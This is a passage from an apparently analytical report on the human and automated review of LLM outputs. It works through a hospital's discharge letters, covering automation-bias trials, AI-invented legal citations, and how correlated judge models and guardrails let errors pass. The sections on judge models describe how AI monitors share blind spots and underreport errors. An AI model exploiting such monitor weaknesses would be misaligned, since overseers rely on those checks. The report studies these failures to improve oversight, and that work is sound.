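Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had altered recommendations. If the whole loss fell on those three, the doctors' scores on them were about 28 percentage points lower. The gap appeared even though doctors did not have to look at the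 recommendations. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Sánchez points out that it had no untrained group either, so it can't show how much the training helped. But 20 hours of training clearly didn't prevent the effect, so providers that hope to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act by telling users about automation bias have reason to doubt that this will be enough.

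Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, included to give the doctors a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour and calculated by averaging the judgements of three LLMs from different families.

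Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. Because the trial tested the cues together, it can't show which ones helped. The case ratings seem the more useful, because they show a doctor where to look. But in work on judge models, Ghafouri found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a rating could give a wrong draft a green light and make a doctor less careful. This could happen in some cases even if scores rise on average.

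An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, found larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, and no LLM was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
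|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced readers did far worse with a wrong suggestion. Sánchez cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but it is weak evidence of how often such advice misleads them at work.

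Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another study in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the software had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately included many such cases. It is still the closest parallel to a discharge letter that leaves out the instruction to stop atenolol, because both require the reader to notice something the software missed.

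A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 difficult consultations with a simulated patient. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. In the rest, it generated them without showing them to the doctor. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

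The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the second figure matters for measuring automation bias. Misleading symptoms can fool the doctor and the software separately, so the raw rate of agreement with wrong output overstates the software's influence. The assistant also helped doctors, who had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations, compared with 62.3% of the others. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

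### Where doctors kept their own judgement

A trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that doctors copied an LLM's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it.

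The researchers checked for copying by testing whether a classifier could tell from a doctor's notes if the doctor had received a chatbot report, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans that the doctors recorded. They took this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text.

The result is reassuring for that kind of use, but it is weaker evidence about signing discharge letters. The specialists met each patient and wrote their own notes, so the report was background reading, on which they spent about 15 seconds. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial couldn't measure whether the specialists would have caught any. A classifier that detects general patterns could also miss the occasional wrong fact that passes from a report into a note.

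Doctors can also ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. The hospital should audit what doctors change as well as what they leave unchanged, since a reviewer can turn a correct dose into a wrong one.

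The strongest evidence for people and AI working together comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial whose full results appeared in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

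Dratsch's experiment and MASAI are compatible, because radiologists may follow a system's mistakes and still do better overall if the system is seldom wrong, and MASAI measured the overall result. The radiologists' task also differs from checking a discharge letter. The Swedish software was an image classifier built for one purpose, and a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. A discharge letter may contain 30 statements, and checking each means going back to the record. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where its output is easy to verify, though no trial has tested this directly.

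### Invented citations in court filings

Court decisions are the fullest public record of what happens when professionals sign text that nobody has checked. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

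The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He told Robert that the main reason was better models and tools, and that the total was not large, all things considered. The database can't be used to confirm this, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, and it doesn't include invented cases that no judge noticed. The latest counts may also rise as more decisions come to light. If Charlotin is right about the cause, the decline isn't evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

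Lawyers can face heavy penalties for filing errors made by AI. A federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Canada, a lawyer who used fabricated citations had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reported that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police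 testimony made up by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

#### Why a signature did not ensure a check

A signature shows who is responsible for a document, but not whether that person opened the cited cases. When several people are responsible, each can assume that another has checked the document, and the last to receive it may not have time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief for which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

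Lawyers don't always check a filing properly even after someone finds errors in it. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for a US campaign group had filed a corrected brief that contained more invented cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

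Some courts now specify what lawyers must check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a statement verifying that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This is better than a general signature because it names the task, but a lawyer can still make the statement without doing the work.

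Human review in scientific publishing also misses made-up references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Co-authors, reviewers and editors all read papers before publication, but none of them may be responsible for looking up every reference.

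Software can check in seconds whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, runs a free lookup service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. A citator catches real cases that are no longer good law because later courts have overturned them. A person still has to read a case to see whether it supports the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a brief concedes a point it should have contested. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models made such concessions. The lookup should come first and run automatically, so that lawyers have more of their review time for these harder errors.

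### Designing the review

In the hospital, software can likewise check that every drug exists and every dose is in range, leaving the doctor to judge whether the letter is right for the patient. Five design choices make the doctor more likely to exercise that judgement.

#### Judging before seeing the draft

Before the draft appears, the doctor fills in a short form listing the drugs the team started, stopped or changed. Software then compares the form with the draft and displays any disagreement. Because the doctor fills in the form first, the draft can't influence the answers, and a drug omitted from the draft shows up as an unmatched entry. The form can also capture a bedside decision that never reached the record.

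*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so the hospital should expect complaints. If the form takes a minute, it would add about 1,560 hours a year to the two-minute reviews, an increase of 50%. The hospital could use the form only for patients on several medicines.

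#### Evidence beside each claim

The screen can show the instruction "Stop taking atenolol" next to the line in the ward notes that records the switch to metoprolol, with that line's date and author. The doctor can then check the instruction without searching the record.

How an LLM presents its reasons affects how well doctors use them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

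Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. The bare diagnosis added 5 points and the ranked list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The ranked list was also the most misleading format. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. With the other two formats, they followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases.

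Part of the step-by-step group's advantage may have come from the model's higher accuracy in that format. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% when it gave a ranked list and only the top entry counted. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted for the model's correctness, still favoured that group.

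For a letter, a link to the record is safer than an explanation written by the model. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping a clinician judge whether the output is correct. But a link can lead to an outdated medication list, and a drug missing from the letter has no link at all, so the screen should also list every drug the patient was taking on admission, with a visible gap beside any the letter doesn't mention.

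#### Planted errors

The hospital can't learn its doctors' catch rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know which errors they missed. It can measure the rate by planting errors in some correct drafts, sending them through the normal queue and counting how many the doctors fix. Airport security services use this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Drapeau proposes a similar test for drug makers' reviewers, but planting errors in daily work measures how doctors perform when they aren't sitting a test.

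When errors are planted in letters to test doctors' review, the software has to block every altered letter from being sent, whatever the doctor does, and restore the original. A fixed gate can enforce this. The software should tell doctors immediately when they miss a planted error, since they get almost no feedback on natural errors. The planted errors should resemble those the model really makes, such as leaving out a stopped drug or giving last year's dose, because the catch rate for obvious mistakes is a poor guide to how often doctors catch subtle ones.

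If the hospital planted 400 errors a year, it could measure a catch rate of about 80% to within four percentage points. Doctors would then see a wrong draft about once in 117 instead of once in 234, which might also keep them more alert. To stay within the limit of ten harmful letters, they would have to catch at least 390 of the 400 natural errors, or 97.5%. Under the zero-failure rule, the hospital could show a catch rate that high with 95% confidence if doctors caught all of 120 planted errors.

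The hospital can't judge individual doctors this way without planting far more errors. Even a doctor who caught 20 out of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate of only 86%. It is better to pool the results by department and use them to change the review, not to punish people. Doctors who fear a bad score may start making needless corrections, so the hospital should count those too. It should tell staff in advance that some drafts are tests, without revealing which.

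#### Limits on load

A hospital can cap the number of letters a doctor reviews in one sitting and record how long each stays open. Very short times, such as ten seconds for a review that should take two minutes, are a warning sign that is easy to record, though longer times don't prove that the doctor was paying attention.

The hospital could also review fewer letters more thoroughly. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes sending an output to a person only if an automatic check finds a problem, the content is critical to safety or the system is uncertain. One of its examples is medication instructions that contradict the patient's structured medication data. Other staff would watch the overall figures and adjust the thresholds. The paper describes a design and reports no tests with users.

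Suppose half of the 93,500 passed drafts involve a change of medicine, and these contain 360 of the 400 errors. With the same 3,100 hours, doctors could spend four minutes on each of these drafts, and one in 130 would be wrong instead of one in 234. But the other half would go out unread with 40 harmful errors, four times the hospital's limit. Selective review is reasonable only if the unread drafts contain far fewer harmful errors than that, and the hospital has to audit them to find out.

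#### Authority to stop

A reviewer needs the power to reject a draft, write the letter from scratch and delay a discharge while the pharmacy checks a dose. Any doctor should also be able to have the tool suspended, for example after finding the same wrong instruction in two letters. Having these powers on paper isn't enough if managers count every delay against the ward. The quality unit in the FDA's letter to Purolea has the legal power to reject documents, but that power is of little use to a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

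Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians overrule the software, though nobody has yet validated this as a measure of safety. A low rate may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them, and planting errors in some drafts can show which is true.

### Loosening review in stages

Full human review can be temporary. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

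Human review offers less protection at each later stage. Approval in advance can prevent a wrong prescription, but a later review can only shorten the harm. A weekly sample leaves most decisions unreviewed, so it mainly shows whether the system as a whole is getting worse.

Reviewing these patients can support only modest claims about safety. If the physician recognises every error and finds none among the first 100 patients, the error rate is probably below 3%. If there are still none after 500, it is probably below 0.6%. That may be enough for this pilot, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most mistakes with those should be mild and reversible.

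A hospital that copied these thresholds for discharge letters would relax review far too early. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 letters without a harmful error, so the first stage would last nearly four months at least. Sampling is also slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the rate of harmful letters rose to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and auditors checked 100 letters a week. They would take ten weeks on average to find a harmful letter, and the hospital would send out about 19 of them in that time.

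The hospital should also decide in advance what will trigger a return to full review, such as a new model version. Doctors who have reviewed only samples for a year will be out of practice, as Bainbridge's argument implies, so they may need training before full review resumes.

### When oversight shifts blame

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people can't reliably spot a system's errors and overrule it at the right moments, as the policies require. A policy that depends on this unreliable check makes a faulty system look acceptable, and it lets the agency and the supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

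Discharge letters show how this could happen. The supplier chose the model and managers decided that two minutes were enough, but if a patient takes both atenolol and metoprolol, the doctor's name is on the letter. Sánchez reports that the claims body for England's health service has received its first negligence claims citing AI as a possible factor. Doctors can face a claim for accepting a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

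The court cases give Green some support. Lawyers have paid the fines, and in the case Brinsa describes, the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Lawyers have always answered for what they sign, and personal liability plausibly gives them a reason to check it. But three years of sanctions didn't stop the number of cases from growing, and Charlotin mostly credits technology for the recent fall.

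The first flaw Green identifies in human oversight is less absolute than his argument requires. Reviewers removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes, and the cues in Qazi and colleagues' trial improved doctors' scores. Green's evidence also concerns government decisions about people, where an overseer often has no clear right answer to check the output against, whereas a medication list usually has one. How well review works therefore depends on the task and how the review is set up, and an organisation can measure how well its own review works.

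Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject that case. For the hospital, this would mean publishing, before launch, the share of planted errors that the doctors caught and the time allowed for each letter.

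## Calculating the errors left when controls are combined

The hospital's residual error rate depends on how often the model is wrong and how much each control lets through:

residual error rate = draft error rate × guardrail's miss rate × reviewers' miss rate on the drafts that the guardrail passed

The model gets 2% of drafts wrong, and the guardrail misses 20% of those, which leaves 400 wrong drafts a year for the doctors to find. If the doctors miss 30% of them, the residual error rate is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0012, or 120 harmful letters. This calculation holds only if staff correct every error the guardrail flags. If they corrected only 95% of those 1,600 errors, another 80 harmful letters would go out.

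### Testing reviewers on what the guardrail passes

A hospital might test its doctors on wrong drafts picked at random, find that they catch 70%, and predict 120 harmful letters. But once the guardrail is running, the doctors have to find the errors it missed, which may be harder to spot. The same doctors could produce these results:

| Wrong drafts | Number | Doctors catch | Doctors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
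| Guardrail flags them | 1,600 | 1,240 (77.5%) | 360 |
| Guardrail passes them | 400 | 160 (40%) | 240 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 600 |

The 70% is accurate, but the formula needs the share of errors that doctors catch among those the guardrail passes. That share is only 40%, so 240 harmful letters go out, twice as many as the hospital predicted.

Assuming that checks miss errors independently underestimates the errors left, by a larger factor with each added check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a series of checks on a set of answers, half of which are wrong. Each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between the checks' misses is 0.3, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means the checks always miss the same errors. After five checks, 4.7% of the released answers are still wrong, about 20 times the share that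 independent checks would leave, because each check removes the easy errors and leaves a harder set for the next. Han tested the model on simulated data, not on real checkers.

A guardrail can also make doctors read less carefully. If the screen marks a draft as "passed", they may catch only 20% of the remaining errors, which leaves 320 harmful letters. The British breast-screening readers described earlier similarly found far fewer cancers when the software had failed to mark them. The hospital therefore has to test its doctors with the same screen they use at work.

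To stay within its limit of ten harmful letters, the hospital would need its doctors to catch 97.5% of the errors that reach them. To show that they can, the doctors would have to catch all of about 120 planted errors that the guardrail had passed. The guardrail passes only one error in five, so the hospital would need to prepare about 600. Even doctors who truly catch 99% of these errors would have only a 30% chance of finding all 120.

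### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers often install two or three copies of a critical part, which protects well against wear because the copies rarely wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to design faults. A single outside cause can also defeat every copy. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

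Safety engineers allow for such common-cause failures with the beta-factor method. Beta is the share of a part's failures whose cause also disables its partner. Suppose each of two pressure sensors fails on one demand in 100. If they failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 10,000. With a beta of 10%, a shared cause disables both on one demand in 1,000, and independent failures add slightly to that. The pair fails about 11 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. A third identical sensor would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

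The hospital's outdated medication lists work the same way. The 200 wrong drafts they cause all pass the guardrail, so they make up half of the 400 that reach the doctors. Doctors who rely on the same lists can't catch that half, which makes the 97.5% target impossible to meet. Han proves more generally that if some errors get past every check of a certain kind, adding more checks of that kind can't bring the error rate below a fixed floor.

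Controls can also share an unwritten assumption. Suppose hospital staff assume that a patient should continue any drug the letter doesn't mention. The author of the prompt, the designer of the guardrail and the doctor would all accept a letter that lists only the new drugs. A patient who reads it as a complete list may stop taking everything else.

People and models also find the same kind of error hard to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest for both. The models' detection rate depended heavily on the prompt. They detected 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the possible types of error, and the false-alarm rate was 20% for both prompts. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the sound examples.

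### Programs written separately that fail together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment shows how often separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

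Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures occurred because different programmers misunderstood the same thing. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not the specification. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent the problem, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

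In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several AI agents.

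Combining the programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting works well against one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

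Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 LLMs wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. These programs all did the same job, whereas a guardrail and a doctor do different ones, so failures in the hospital could overlap less.

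### Language models that make the same mistakes

The evidence is more direct when the guardrail is a judge model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A judge model is likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

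A panel of judges whose errors are correlated provides fewer independent votes than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges with an average correlation r provides k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, so the nine models provided about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6.

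When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same company (a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.44). Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the counted errors are reasonable disagreements. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were only as informative as 2.7 independent ones.

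Comparing models in pairs can still understate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations predicted. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A hospital with three or more controls should nevertheless count the errors that get past all of them, rather than estimate their number from pairs of controls.

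A better writing model can also make an existing guardrail less effective. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), one judge checked school maths answers from Qwen models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. One explanation, from *Variation in Verification* (2025), is that weaker models make errors that are easier for a judge to reject, such as contradicting themselves. If the hospital's next model halved the number of wrong drafts to 1,000 but the guardrail's miss rate doubled to 40%, the doctors would still receive 400 wrong drafts, and those would probably be harder to spot.

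The hospital wouldn't notice this from the guardrail's own reports. When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on a judge's corrections, the error rate estimated using the judge stayed near 3%, while the true rate rose from 14% to as much as 32%. Someone has to check a sample of the drafts the guardrail passed against other evidence.

### What a partly independent check adds

Supporters of layered controls can reply that a second check doesn't have to be fully independent to be useful. The hospital can calculate how useful it is. If two checks each miss a share a of errors, and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is a² + r·a(1 − a). If the checks have different miss rates, a and b, that share is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

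The table applies this to a guardrail that misses 20% of all wrong drafts and doctors who miss 30%. Without the doctors' review, 400 harmful letters would go out. The doctors take about 3,100 hours a year to read the drafts that the guardrail passes.

| Correlation | Harmful letters left | Harmful letters prevented by doctors | Hours of reading per letter prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 280 | 11 |
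| 0.2 | 193 | 207 | 15 |
| 0.33 | 240 | 160 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 340 | 60 | 52 |

The supporters are right that partial independence has value. Even at a correlation of 0.6, the doctors prevent 60 harmful letters a year, and many hospitals would consider that worth 52 hours each. But the hospital can't claim a residual of 120 letters unless it has shown that the correlation is close to zero.

The calculation also assumes that adding one control doesn't weaken another. Suppose the hospital buys a guardrail that misses 80% of wrong drafts. Without it, doctors would catch 70% of the 2,000 wrong drafts and miss 600. With it, 1,600 wrong drafts reach the doctors marked as "passed". If the mark makes them check less carefully and catch only 20%, 1,280 harmful letters go out, more than twice as many as with no guardrail.

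To measure the overlap, the hospital can give the same 400 wrong drafts to the guardrail and to doctors who can't see its results. If their misses are independent, about 24 drafts should get past both. At a correlation of 0.33, about 48 would. Han recommends using errors the writing model made, because a check that catches other errors well may still miss the kind this model tends to make.

### Reducing the overlap

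The most useful change depends on what the guardrail misses. Suppose it passes 400 errors, of which 200 come from outdated lists, 120 are omissions and 80 are other mistakes, and that doctors who see the "passed" mark catch 80 of the 400. The table compares three changes, using invented catch rates.

| Cause of error | Reach the doctors now | Left now | Left with a second data source | Left with a non-LLM check for omissions | Left with the verdict hidden | Left with all three changes |
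|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated list | 200 | 200 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Omission | 120 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| Other | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 320 | 160 | 239 | 240 | 53 |

A second data source helps most in this example because it is the only change that can reveal an outdated list. The table assumes that comparing the list with the pharmacy's record catches 80% of the outdated entries.

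The non-LLM check is the software comparison of drug lists described earlier. Ghafouri's results suggest that such fixed rules can have very different weaknesses from judge models. The rules missed 29% of the planted errors and the judges missed 13%. If these misses were independent, about 4% of the errors would have got past both. In fact 3% did, so there is no sign of a shared weakness, at least on those simple tasks.

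Hiding the guardrail's verdict prevents it from influencing the doctor, but can't remove a shared source of error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in six fairly small models that answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers and were especially likely to accept their own. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Checks worked better when the model had to look for one specific feature in the image that would show whether the answer was right.

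Doctors are trained differently from these models and may have met the patient, so hiding the verdict will probably help doctors more. Warnings also help people find errors, so the software can show any warnings after the doctor has recorded a first judgement. With all three changes, 53 harmful letters would still go out each year, 40 of them because the second data source did not reveal an outdated list.

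## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or redesign

The hospital's best set of controls still leaves 53 harmful letters a year, which exceeds the hospital's limit of ten. Whether the hospital should use the tool depends on four questions. Do the sector's rules allow the use? Has the hospital shown that the residual error rate is below the target? Can staff reverse a wrong output before it does harm? Can they detect changes to the model, its software and its data?

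The rules come first because a low error rate doesn't permit a use they prohibit. For the second question, the whole confidence interval has to lie below the target, not just the estimate. Reversibility determines when the organisation needs this evidence. A bank that holds each payment for a day can gather it in live use, because staff can cancel the wrong payments. If outputs take effect at once, the organisation needs the evidence before launch. The last question matters because the evidence may no longer apply once the system changes.

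| Rules allow the use | Error rate shown to be below target | Errors reversible in time | Changes detectable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Any | Refuse, or redesign the task so that the rules allow it |
| Yes | Yes | Any | Yes | Deploy, with the controls that the evidence covers |
| Yes | Yes | Any | No | Restrict to outputs that staff can reverse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Restrict to a trial that holds each output until someone has checked it |
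| Yes | No | Yes | No | Redesign |
| Yes | No | No | Any | Redesign |

The hospital's rules allow the tool, but its error rate is too high and a wrong dose is irreversible once a patient has swallowed it. The table therefore points to a redesign. Ordinary software could build the medication section from the patient's record, while the LLM writes only the account of the hospital stay. That should remove most of the 13 errors a year that don't come from outdated lists. The other 40 would remain, because the software would copy outdated entries just as the LLM does. To meet its error limit, the hospital would also have to confirm lists with patients and catch at least 30 of those 40.

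### What refusing costs

A redesign takes time, and doctors make mistakes in the letters they write meanwhile. Suppose again that doctors working without the tool make a harmful medication error in 1% of letters, or 1,000 a year. If the tool would reduce that to 53 a year, each month of delay adds about 79 harmful letters. Even if pharmacists and family doctors catch four in five of these, about 16 more patients a month are affected.

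The hospital can check this comparison much faster than it can prove that it meets its limit. A sample of 3,000 signed letters, or 11 days of output, should contain about 30 harmful errors under the old process and one or two under the new one. If the audit confirms the difference, the hospital has a good reason to depart from the table. It could use the tool on wards where pharmacists already confirm medication lists with patients, and set a date for finishing the redesign. If doctors' own error rate is 0.05%, the hospital could refuse the tool without reducing safety, though it would give up the time savings.

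If a doctor needs ten minutes to write a letter and three to check a draft, the hospital's doctors would spend about 11,700 more hours a year on letters without the model. Late letters can also cause errors, because a family doctor who hasn't received the new medication list may keep prescribing from the old one. Without an approved tool, some staff may paste records into a public chatbot, which has none of the hospital's controls.

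Amer and colleagues ask anyone proposing a restriction to assess the harm from what it blocks as well as what it lets through, since the blocked material may include a warning or a remedy. Researchers have measured such losses in a few settings. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, radiologists found fewer cancers without AI support than with it, though the AI wasn't an LLM.

### The LLM extracts and a rule engine decides

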